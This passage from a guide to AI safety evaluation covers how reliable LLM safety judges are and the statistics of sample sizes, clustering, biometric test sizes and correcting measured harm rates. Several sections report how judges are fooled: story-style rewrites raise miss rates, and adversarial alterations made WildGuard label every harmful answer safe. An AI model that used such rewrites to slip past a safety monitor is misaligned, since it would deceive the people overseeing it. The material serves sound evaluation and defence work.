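A judge can also agree with people for the wrong reason. Chatbots usually apologise when they refuse, so a judge that just looks for apologies will do well on a test set where most safe answers contain one. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges for this bias. They showed each judge an answer and a copy with an apology added at the start, and asked which was safer. The two were otherwise identical, so the right response was a tie. The most affected judge, GPT-4 Turbo, preferred the apologetic copy by a margin of up to 98 percentage points.

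That figure comes from pairs in which the apology was the only difference. In a more realistic test, the judges compared answers from two different models, and the researchers added apologies to all of one model's answers. This changed that model's win rate by at most 15 points. Swapping the order of the two answers had a larger effect, up to 29 points. The effects also differed between judges. Command R marked apologetic answers *down*, while apologies hardly affected the larger Command R Plus. A judge's agreement with people didn't predict how well it resisted such changes. All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier, so these numbers may not apply to current models.

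Eiras and colleagues studied judges that label one answer at a time. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports and stories. A person who relabelled the rewritten answers agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting hardly changed which answers were harmful. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each judge missed.

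| Judge | Original answers | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 18 of 50 harmful answers on stories, up from 6, so its false negative rate rose by 0.24. The exact size of the effect is uncertain with a sample this small, but ShieldGemma also missed 10 more on stories. The HarmBench classifier also raised fewer false alarms on stories, so its accuracy fell only from 83% to 75%, which would have hidden much of the increase in misses.

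They also altered answers to mislead the judges. WildGuard had been the most accurate judge on the original answers, but it labelled every harmful answer safe under two of the three alterations. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers therefore doesn't show how well it will perform when a generator or user has an incentive to fool it.

The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the results. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm and tested each with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but from 3.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1. Much of the variation came from requests for copyrighted text, which made up a quarter of the test. The harmful rate for copyright moved by 39.6 points, while no other category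 moved by more than 5.4. People could reasonably disagree about whether a close paraphrase is a violation, and a vague definition leaves the judge to decide.

Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which version was right. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 versions, so ranking it first is safe, but the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the wording.

Clear instructions may influence a judge less than the evaluator expects. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 judges would apply a safety policy that differed from the usual one, for example by treating neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. The judges mostly kept to the notion of safety they had acquired in training. They were better at using new facts. When prompts contained recent slang, a short explanation of the term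 raised the judges' average F1 score (a combination of precision and sensitivity) by 0.06. An evaluator with an unusual policy therefore needs labels for the cases where the policy departs from common practice, since a standard validation set won't contain them.

### Consistent but wrong

A judge's consistency doesn't show that its verdicts are valid. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent, but its verdicts wouldn't depend on what the answers said. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on three general benchmarks, none specifically about safety, and collected about 541,000 judgments. One judge, Qwen 3 8B, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, so its verdicts hardly changed when they repeated the test. It also chose the answer in one of the two positions 69% of the time, although every pair appeared in both orders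 and an unbiased judge would choose each position equally often.

The paper also warns that raw agreement exaggerates how good judges are. On one benchmark, about 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. The paper attributes the gap to chance, but chance can't explain all of it. With three equally common labels, expected agreement is 1/3, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The 85% figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, and trouble with ties probably explains much of the remaining gap.

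Raw agreement can also make safety judges that label single answers look more reliable than they are. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same answers in six languages. On questions about regulated advice and automated decisions, such as credit scores, GPT-4o-Mini's safety verdicts were identical across languages in 100% of cases. The paper gives no chance-corrected value for this result, presumably because the judge gave every answer the same label. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the same English answers unsafe. Across all six judges, raw agreement on the safety of these answers was 74%, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters, was −0.04. For violence and similar harms, alpha was 0.60. Validating a judge on violent content may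 therefore not show whether it is reliable on financial advice.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests judges that decide whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Like *AutoMetrics*, it uses both harmless and meaningful edits. Some edits changed a claim's style, and others changed its meaning, for instance by turning "may improve performance" into a confident statement. Human annotators confirmed which edits changed the correct verdict. With thresholds set so that the seven judges were about equally steady, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the meaning. The drift guard in Frias's audit had the same fault in an extreme form, since it approved every rewrite it received.

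### Where judges agree with people

People disagree about harm as well, so perfect agreement isn't a realistic standard. In several studies, a judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another:

| Study | Measure | Judge and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) | Kappa | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *MUSE* (2026) | Kappa | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| *Chain of Risk* (2026) | Correlation of severity scores | 0.82 | 0.78 |

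All three checks are small, with 80 to 140 items for the judge. *Chain of Risk* balanced its sample, and *MUSE* selected items based on the judge's verdicts, so neither raw agreement rate would apply to ordinary outputs.

Larger and more recent samples give similar results. In *DailySafe* (2026), a November test of how chatbots handle everyday hazards, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the manual safety label on 269 of 300 randomly chosen conversations, or 89.7%. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers rechecked the cases where the judge and the label disagreed. That could correct human errors that counted against the judge, but not errors that the judge shared.

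*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested whether a judge remains accurate on text from new generators. Its judge agreed with human labels on 86.4% of an older set of texts. The researchers then labelled 900 random texts from nine newer models, and the judge agreed with 87.6% of those labels. A change of generator therefore doesn't always make a judge less accurate, at least when nobody is using jailbreaks.

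These results are compatible with *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which audited older judges, all specialised for safety, mostly on answers that had already fooled another judge. We can't assume that Claude Opus 5.5 would do as badly on those answers, or that it would reach 90%.

A judge that agrees well with human labels on average can still do poorly on some types of response. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), an automated pipeline sorted responses into six types, and one person labelled 105 of them. The pipeline matched 67 of the 74 responses that the person called compliance, refusal or a request for clarification, but only 5 of the other 31. If a safety claim depends on borderline answers, such as partial compliance, the evaluator needs to measure agreement on those answers separately.

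### Validating a judge for a particular evaluation

1. Label flagged and unflagged answers from the generator and test that the claim covers, following the earlier procedure for generated images. Give the labellers the same written policy as the judge. Their agreement with each other shows how much agreement to expect from the judge.
2. Calculate sensitivity and specificity for each kind of harm and each kind of prompt. An average over violence and financial advice describes neither.
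3. Build style-matched pairs. Rewrite some harmful and some harmless answers in the styles that the generators use, and have a person confirm that the labels still hold. Then make small edits that do change the correct label, such as replacing the harmful part of an answer with harmless text in the same style.
4. Run the judge at least three times on the same answers, with stored responses switched off, and count the verdicts that change. If the judge compares two answers, show every pair in both orders. Try a few equivalent wordings of the instructions, choose one using part of the labelled data, and report its error rates on the rest.
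5. Freeze the judge before scoring the real outputs. This covers the exact model version, the instructions, the settings and the rule that turns its reply into a verdict.

The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry benchmark, calibrated its panel of judges on 859 human-labelled responses from 12 systems. It later added two jailbreak methods that those responses don't cover, so the labels give no direct evidence about the judges' errors with those methods. The responses came from only 15 original requests, which is a narrow base for a general safety claim. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses, and one person labelled the rest.

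The style test matters most when the evaluation compares generators. Here are invented results for 40 harmful and 40 harmless answers, each in two styles:

| | Plain style | Narrative style |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged | 37 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 4 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

With this judge, a generator that writes stories would look about a quarter safer than an equally harmful one that writes plain prose. The evaluator could look for a judge without this weakness, or measure the judge's sensitivity separately for each generator.

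Repeated runs are worthwhile even at settings that should make a model's output repeatable. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that up to 5.7% of a judge's votes changed between runs at such settings, although the overall win rates moved by less than 1 point. Averaging over runs reduces this noise but does not remove consistent bias.

The evaluator should also count the answers for which the judge gives no usable verdict. In the *MUSE* validation sample, a content policy blocked 30 of 170 items, leaving them without a usable verdict. A person should label such items. Dropping them could lower the measured rate of harm, because a filter is more likely to block harmful text than harmless text.

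An evaluator can easily freeze an open-weight judge by keeping a copy. Companies can change a hosted model without notice, as Norman and colleagues warn. One precaution is to set aside a few hundred labelled answers and rescore them at the start and end of every evaluation. If the verdicts shift more than they do between repeated runs of the same model, the judge has changed and its old error rates no longer apply. When the provider retires the model, the evaluator has to validate the replacement and rescore the stored answers with it before comparing new results with old.

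## Choosing the number of samples

### When the test finds nothing

Suppose an evaluator generates 3,000 faces and none of them imitates a real person. The true rate could still be above zero. If each face has a probability $p$ of being a likeness, the chance that $N$ independent faces contain none is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

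By the *rule of 3*, if n samples produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Zero failures in 3,000 samples therefore supports a bound of 0.1%, and zero in 300 supports only 1%. In the NIST slides *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, Iyer (2015) considers the approximation good enough from about 30 trials. With 10 trials, the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

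A plan that depends on a perfect result is risky. If the true rate is 0.05%, half of what the claim allows, 3,000 faces will contain no likeness only 22% of the time. A larger test can tolerate a few:

| Likenesses found | Faces needed to support "at most 0.1%" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,750 |

With 7,750 faces and up to three likenesses allowed, the same generator passes 46% of the time. The evaluator has to fix the number of faces in advance, because adding more after each failure until the bound looks acceptable invalidates its 95% confidence level.

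The rule applies to real likenesses, so a person first has to remove the accidental matches that come from searching many people. Correcting for likenesses that the recogniser misses adds more uncertainty.

### When the test has to measure a rate

An evaluator who expects errors wants to know how precisely the test measures their rate. If the expected number of errors is $k$ and errors are rare and independent, the count typically varies by about $\sqrt{k}$. The 90% margin of error is therefore about $1.645/\sqrt{k}$ of the rate, or 30% when $k$ is 30. This gives the *rule of 30*: with at least 30 observed errors, an evaluator can be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one.

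Mansfield and Wayman give the example of 30 false non-matches in 3,000 independent trials, a rate of 1%, and put the true rate between 0.7% and 1.3%. At a rate of 0.1%, observing 30 errors would take about 30,000 trials. Halving the margin takes nearly four times as many errors, since Iyer gives 73 errors for a margin of 20% and 276 for a margin of 10%.

Iyer also warns against applying the rule by testing until 30 errors turn up, because the size of the test would then be unknown beforehand. It is better to set the test size by dividing 30 by the expected error rate. If the test ends with fewer errors than planned, an exact interval still works. For example, five errors in 3,000 trials give a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.39%.

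### Why 4,950 pairs are not 4,950 trials

Both rules assume independent trials, but the trials in recogniser tests are almost never independent. A hundred people with one photograph each give 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 non-mated pairs, but each person appears in 99 of them. If the recogniser confuses one person's face with many others, that person can produce most of the false matches, and a different hundred people might not include anyone like that.

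The size of the effect depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the results of two pairs that share a person. Each pair shares a person with $2(n-2)$ others, so the variance of the measured FMR is larger than for independent pairs by a factor of

$$1 + 2(n-2)\rho.$$

Dividing the number of pairs by this factor gives the number of independent pairs that would be equally informative. For a hundred people:

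| Correlation between pairs that share a person | Equivalent independent pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,950 |
| 0.02 | 1,006 |
| 0.1 | 240 |
| 0.5 | 50 |

Doubling the number of people from 100 to 200 quadruples the number of pairs to 19,900, but at a correlation of 0.1, the equivalent number of independent pairs only doubles, from 240 to 490. The amount of information therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of people, not the number of pairs.

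It is still worth scoring every pair. A hundred people could form 50 independent pairs with nobody in common, but Mansfield and Wayman report that comparing everyone with everyone gives a more precise estimate, even though the resulting 4,950 pairs are dependent. The rule of 3 assumes independent samples, so 4,950 is not a valid sample size for it.

Repeated samples from one person cause a similar problem. Mansfield and Wayman advise first recruiting as many people as is practical, and only then collecting enough samples from each. But repeats take little extra effort. In their example, the same effort could collect one recording session from each of 240 volunteers or six attempts from each of 200, and they prefer the second design.

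For a generator, the prompt often plays the part of the person. If a prompt names someone the generator has memorised, most of a hundred images from it may be likenesses. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, also applies to model evaluation:

$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(m-1).$$

Here $m$ is the number of samples per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between samples from the same prompt. With 50 prompts, $m = 100$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect is 30.7, so the 5,000 images are equivalent to about 163 independent ones. Even if all 5,000 are clean, the test can't rule out that up to 6% of such prompts reliably produce a likeness, because the evaluator has tried only 50 prompts and the rule of 3 gives 3/50. Applying the rule to the 5,000 images would give a bound of 0.06%, but that treats them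 as independent.

Losses of this size occur in practice. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing language models, cites earlier work in which standard errors that allow for repeated answers to the same question were more than three times as large as the usual ones. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to cutting the sample to a ninth of its size.

### Resampling whole prompts

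Evaluators rarely know the correlation beforehand, but they can estimate its effect from the data. The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the results already collected. It has to draw all the results for a prompt or person together, because drawing them individually would ignore the correlation between them.

Suppose ten prompts, with ten images each, give 12 likenesses:

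| Prompt | A to F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likenesses in 10 images | 0 each | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Someone who ignored the prompts would draw 100 images with replacement from the original 100, calculate the rate, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those rates would range from 6% to 19%.

To resample by prompt, the evaluator draws ten prompts with replacement from A to J and keeps all ten images for each. One draw might be A, B, B, D, E, G, H, I, J, J, which contains 18 likenesses. Another might be A, A, C, D, F, F, G, G, H, I, which contains 7. About a third of the draws leave out J. The middle 95% of the estimates runs from 2% to 25%, nearly twice as wide as before. Judging by the standard errors, the 100 images give about the same precision as 27 independent ones.

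Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because ten prompts give a poor estimate of how much prompts vary. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for a related method of estimating standard errors. With only 11 to 20 groups, tests that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time.

The procedure has more steps for a false match rate because each comparison involves two people. Mansfield and Wayman draw people with replacement. For each person drawn, they draw from the other people's reference samples, and then from that person's own attempts. They recommend at least 1,000 repetitions for a 95% interval. An evaluator comparing generated faces with real people should resample both the prompts and the people.

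The bootstrap doesn't give a useful interval when a run has no failures, because every resample also has none and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The rule of 3 is needed instead, applied with attention to the number of prompts or people.

### The FIDO test sizes

The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) applies these ideas in a certification programme. FIDO is an industry association that sets standards for logging in without passwords, and accredited laboratories test recognisers for it. The requirements limit the false accept rate (FAR), which is like an FMR but counts a whole login transaction, possibly with several attempts, as one trial. The bounds in the last two columns apply if the laboratory finds no false accepts.

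| FAR limit | Minimum people | Pairs | Upper bound, 80% confidence | Upper bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 300 | 0.54% | 1.0% |
| 0.033% (1 in 3,000) | 100 | 4,950 | 0.0325% | 0.061% |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 245 | 29,890 | 0.0054% | 0.010% |

FIDO requires only the 80% confidence bound to be below the limit, which replaces the 3 in the rule with 1.61. A recogniser whose true rate is exactly at the limit would therefore pass about one time in five. The 100-person test needs this lower confidence level, because the 95% bound would be above the limit even if the recogniser made no errors.

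If there are false accepts, the laboratory resamples by person, at least 1,000 times. FIDO simulated this for 245 people with five transactions each, or 298,900 comparisons. A recogniser could make up to 23 false accepts and still meet the 0.01% limit at 80% confidence, or 17 at 95%. But the simulation spread the errors at random over all the comparisons. In a real test, a few easily confused people may account for most of the errors, which would widen the confidence interval and reduce the number of false accepts permitted.

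The rule for clean runs has no such protection, since it gives a bound of 0.01% by treating all 29,890 pairs as independent. But 245 people can form only 122 pairs with nobody in common, which would give a bound of 3/122, or 2.5%. The evidence from a clean run supports a bound somewhere between the two. An evaluator who borrows FIDO's numbers should treat them as minimums.

### Estimating false matches too rare to observe

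Searches of large training sets need very low false match rates. By the rule of 30, measuring a false match rate of 0.0001% takes 30 million non-mated comparisons, typically from several thousand people. *Information technology — Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models* (ISO/IEC 5152:2024) describes a way to estimate such rates from fewer people, by fitting a curve to the highest non-mated scores and extending it beyond them.

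One version uses the generalized Pareto distribution. The evaluator picks a high score $\mu$ and fits the curve only to the scores above it. If a share $q$ of all non-mated scores exceeds $\mu$, the estimated FMR at a higher threshold $s$ is

$$\mathrm{FMR}(s) = q\left(1+\xi\,\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale of the tail and $\xi$ its shape. When $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $q\,e^{-(s-\mu)/\sigma}$. The other version divides the scores into blocks and fits a related curve to the highest few in each block, usually between one and five.

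Suppose an evaluator has 20,000 non-mated scores and none is above the threshold of 0.60. The rule of 3 gives a bound of 0.015% if the pairs are independent. For the tail method, 200 scores are above $\mu = 0.40$, so $q$ is 1%, and the fit gives $\sigma = 0.03$. With $\sigma$ held fixed, the estimate depends on $\xi$ as follows:

| Shape $\xi$ | Estimated FMR at 0.60 |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.000017% |
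| 0 | 0.0013% |
| 0.1 | 0.006% |

With 200 scores in the tail, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.07, which is too large to clearly distinguish these values, yet the estimates differ by a factor of more than 300. The confidence interval, which ISO/IEC requires evaluators to report, therefore matters more than the estimate.

The method assumes that scores above the observed range follow the same curve as the highest observed scores. With $\xi = -0.1$, for example, the fitted curve ends at 0.70, which implies that two strangers could never score above that. Evaluators can check the fit by plotting the observed scores against the predicted ones and by confirming that $\xi$ stays steady when they change $\mu$, but neither check tests the curve beyond the observed scores.

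Who is in the sample also matters. Relatives or a group of similar-looking people can produce a small second peak at the top of the scores, and the standard suggests analysing such groups separately. If the sample contains no twins, the curve can't predict how twins will score. In a likeness audit, real copies could also create a second peak, so the evaluator should fit the curve to comparisons that can't include copies. The usual fitting method also treats the scores as independent, so the evaluator should compute the interval by resampling people rather than individual scores.

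Mansfield and Wayman were stricter in 2002, writing that "under no circumstances" should a statistical model replace the observed scores. Their caution still makes sense when a safety claim depends only on the extrapolated figure. A tail estimate is more useful for choosing a candidate threshold, which the evaluator then tests on as many new people as possible. Tail estimates need a continuous score, so they don't work with a judge model that answers only "harmful" or "safe".

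### Prompts, people, seeds and judge runs

An AI evaluation has several things it could sample more of. It can cover more people or more prompts, generate more outputs per prompt with different random seeds (the numbers that start the generator's random choices), or run the judge more often on each output. With $P$ prompts, $S$ seeds per prompt and $J$ judge runs per output, the squared standard error of the measured rate is roughly

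$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{V_\text{prompt}}{P} + \frac{V_\text{seed}}{PS} + \frac{V_\text{judge}}{PSJ},$$

where each $V$ is the variance from that source. More prompts reduce all three terms, while more judge runs reduce only the last.

A hypothetical generator has an average harmful rate of 12%. Its per-prompt rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so $V_\text{prompt}$ is 0.04. Seeds and a single judge run contribute the remaining variance, 0.0656.

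| Design | Outputs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts, 100 seeds each | 1,000 | 6.4 points |
| 100 prompts, 10 seeds each | 1,000 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 prompts, 1 seed each | 1,000 | 1.0 point |
| 100 prompts, 100 seeds each | 10,000 | 2.0 points |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 outputs on the same 100 prompts hardly lowers the standard error, and rerunning the judge helps just as little. If 5% of its verdicts change between runs, averaging away all of that noise would lower the standard error in the second row from 2.2 to 2.1 points. A few runs on a subset are enough to confirm that the noise is small.

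Good prompts can be expensive, however, especially if experts write them. The most economical number of seeds per prompt is

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a prompt}}{\text{cost of an output}}\times\frac{V_\text{seed}}{V_\text{prompt}}}.$$

If a prompt costs 20 times as much as an output, this comes to about six. The new prompts must also be different requests. For example, an evaluator using the MLCommons benchmark's labelled responses should resample the 15 original requests. In a likeness audit, the evaluator should treat people the same way as requests, because a generator may have memorised one celebrity and not another.

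More seeds are the right choice for a claim about persistent users, and they also help if the claim covers only a fixed list of prompts. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its guidance on statistical models, calls performance on a fixed list *benchmark accuracy* and performance on the wider population of similar questions *generalized accuracy*. Generalized accuracy needs wider intervals because a different list might have given a different result. A difference between two models can therefore be significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy. Most safety claims are about prompts that users haven't written yet, so they need the wider interval.

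NIST also fits models that separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. Language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about tables and one about logic. Repeated answers varied less on the table questions, but the table questions differed more from one another. Extra repeats would therefore help more on the logic questions. Evaluators can estimate the same two variances for a safety test by running a small pilot.

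The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends power analysis in its *Best Practice* (2026). This means calculating beforehand how likely a test is to detect an effect of a given size. The document also advises weighing the number of items and repeated trials against the budget. It mainly covers capability tests and excludes red-teaming, but the same arithmetic applies here. According to ExecutiveGov, a draft NIST guide on automated benchmarks recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors.

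A comparison between two generators can often use fewer prompts if both receive the same ones. The evaluator can then calculate the difference for each prompt and resample those differences. Suppose each generator's rate has a standard error of 2.2 points. With separate prompts, the difference between the rates has a standard error of 3.1 points. With shared prompts and a correlation of 0.7 between the generators' results, that standard error falls to 1.7 points.

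### Splitting the sample by group

A claim about every demographic group requires a full-sized test in each one. If 3,000 clean trials support a bound of 0.1% overall, ten groups need 30,000. To be 95% confident that all ten bounds hold, the evaluator needs about 99.5% confidence in each. This changes the 3 in the rule to 5.3 and raises the total to 53,000 trials.

When a sample is divided into groups, the number of pairs within each group falls faster than the number of people. Splitting 245 people into ten groups of about 24 leaves only 276 pairs within each group, less than 1% of the original 29,890. Even if those pairs are independent, a run with no errors gives an upper bound of 1.1% on each group's error rate. Testing each group at FIDO's strictest limit would take 245 people per group, or 2,450 in all.

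The FIDO Alliance's optional demographic test covers only false rejections, which must stay below 6% in each group of age, gender or skin tone. The test has at least 50 people per group. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, so even a test with no false accepts could not show that a group's false accept rate is below about 0.24%. An evaluator with a limited budget can better support a claim about three well-sampled groups than a claim about ten small ones.

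## Correcting a measured rate for the scorer's mistakes

An evaluator can estimate the true rate of harm from the measured rate if the scorer's sensitivity and specificity are known. The calculation takes one line, but for rare harms it only works if both values are known very accurately.

### From the flagged share to the true share

A scorer flags some harmful outputs correctly and some harmless ones by mistake. If $\pi$ is the true share of harmful outputs, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the share it flags is on average

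$$f = \pi\,\mathrm{Se} + (1-\pi)(1-\mathrm{Sp}).$$

Collecting the terms in $\pi$ gives $f = \pi(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1) + (1-\mathrm{Sp})$, so

$$\pi = \frac{f+\mathrm{Sp}-1}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}.$$

The numerator is the measured rate minus the rate at which the scorer flags harmless outputs. The denominator is the rate at which it flags harmful outputs minus the rate at which it flags harmless ones. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test.

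Suppose a scorer flags 20 of 2,000 outputs, or 1%. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.995, the corrected rate is 0.005/0.895, or about 0.56%. That is about 11 harmful outputs, which account for 10 of the flags, while the other 10 are false positives from the 1,989 harmless outputs. If the specificity were 0.990 instead, 2,000 harmless outputs would produce 20 flags, so the corrected rate would be zero.

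| Specificity | Corrected rate, sensitivity 0.90 | Corrected rate, sensitivity 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 1.11% | 1.43% |
| 0.995 | 0.56% | 0.72% |
| 0.990 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.985 | −0.56% | −0.73% |

Half a percentage point of specificity changes the corrected rate more here than 20 points of sensitivity, because nearly all the outputs are harmless and the scorer could wrongly flag any of them. If the scorer had flagged 800 of the 2,000 outputs, lowering the specificity from 0.995 to 0.990 would have reduced the corrected rate only from 44.1% to 43.8%.

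*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar criticisms. The formula corrects a raw rate of 5% to 2.1% but leaves a raw rate of 20% unchanged, because at that rate the misses and false alarms cancel out.

### How certain the corrected rate is

The correction adds uncertainty, because the evaluator has to estimate the error rates too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper in the proceedings of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, combine the Rogan–Gladen estimator with a confidence interval that allows for this. They count correct answers instead of harmful ones, but the mathematics is the same. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

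$$\frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n}+(1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{Sp}(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{m_0}+\pi^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of scored outputs, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of labelled harmless and harmful outputs. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Before calculating it, the method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each labelled group, and about two of each to the scored outputs, so that a small sample without mistakes doesn't look like proof of a perfect judge. It also shifts the centre of the interval slightly.

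In the example, suppose we estimate specificity from 1,000 labelled harmless outputs and sensitivity from 100 labelled harmful ones. The interval then runs from 0% to 1.3%. The correction lowers the estimate from 1% to 0.56%, but the data still don't rule out a true rate of 1% or more. About half of the variance comes from the specificity labels and nearly all the rest from the 2,000 scored outputs. The sensitivity labels contribute less than 1% of the variance, so labelling more harmful outputs would hardly narrow the interval.

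Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the labels:

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{f}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-\mathrm{Sp}}{1-\mathrm{Se}}}.$$

Here the rule gives about 22 harmless outputs for every harmful one. The suggested pilot for estimating the error rates used in the rule has, for example, ten outputs of each kind. That is too few to tell a specificity of 99.5% from one of 95%, so a test for rare harms needs a larger pilot.

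*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen et al., 2026) adapts the correction to claims with a fixed limit. If the claim is "fewer than 1% of outputs are harmful", a generator exactly at the limit would produce about 28 flags in the example: 18 from its 20 harmful outputs and 10 from the harmless ones. The test lowers that number to allow for chance and for uncertainty in the error rates. With the labels above, a generator passes only if the scorer flags 16 outputs or fewer, which limits the chance of passing a generator at or above 1% to about 5%. If the evaluator knew the error rates exactly, the cutoff would be 19 flags, so the generator with 20 flags fails either way.

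All of this work with the judge is only worthwhile if it beats using the human labels directly. People could instead label a random sample of the outputs, and the evaluator could report the share they find harmful. Lee and colleagues compare the two for the same number of labels. With many labels and unlimited judge verdicts, the corrected judge gives the more precise estimate if

$$\pi(1-\pi) \ge \frac{(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{Sp}(1-\mathrm{Sp})+\pi\,\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}{(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)^2}.$$

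If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above 85% even in the easiest case, when half the outputs are harmful. When 1% are harmful, both must be above 99%. The judge in the example falls short, because the left side of the inequality is 0.0056 and the right side is 0.0068.

Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None met the condition, though the strongest, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini met it. Neither benchmark is about safety, so an evaluator has to check the condition for the judge and the harm in question.

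### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the human labels only to learn the judge's error rates. If people have labelled a random sample of the generator's outputs, those labels also give a direct estimate of the true rate, and *prediction-powered inference* (PPI) makes use of both. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the judge's rate on the unlabelled outputs and subtract its average error on the labelled ones:

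$$\pi_\text{PPI} = f_\text{unlabelled} - (f_\text{labelled} - y_\text{labelled}),$$

where $y_\text{labelled}$ is the share that people call harmful. Suppose a judge flags 12% of 10,000 unlabelled outputs. People label another 500 at random and find 50 harmful. The judge flags 60 of those 500, catching 40 of the harmful ones and raising 20 false alarms. Its rate is therefore 2 points too high, and the estimate is 12% − 2% = 10%.

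A tuned version, *PPI++* (2023), adjusts how much the judge's verdicts count:

$$\pi_\lambda = y_\text{labelled} + \lambda\,(f_\text{unlabelled} - f_\text{labelled}).$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the human labels alone, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is ordinary PPI. The software picks the value that gives the smallest variance, which is about 0.61 in the example. All the methods give an estimate of 10% here, but with different precision:

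| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±2.8 points |
| Human labels alone | ±2.6 points |
| PPI | ±2.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.9 points |

PPI++ makes the 500 labels worth about 930. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is slightly worse than ignoring the judge altogether.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI always has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes as labels. The judges were poor, with sensitivity and specificity adding up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where guessing gives 1. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen, so the Rogan–Gladen intervals covered most of the possible range from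 0 to 1.

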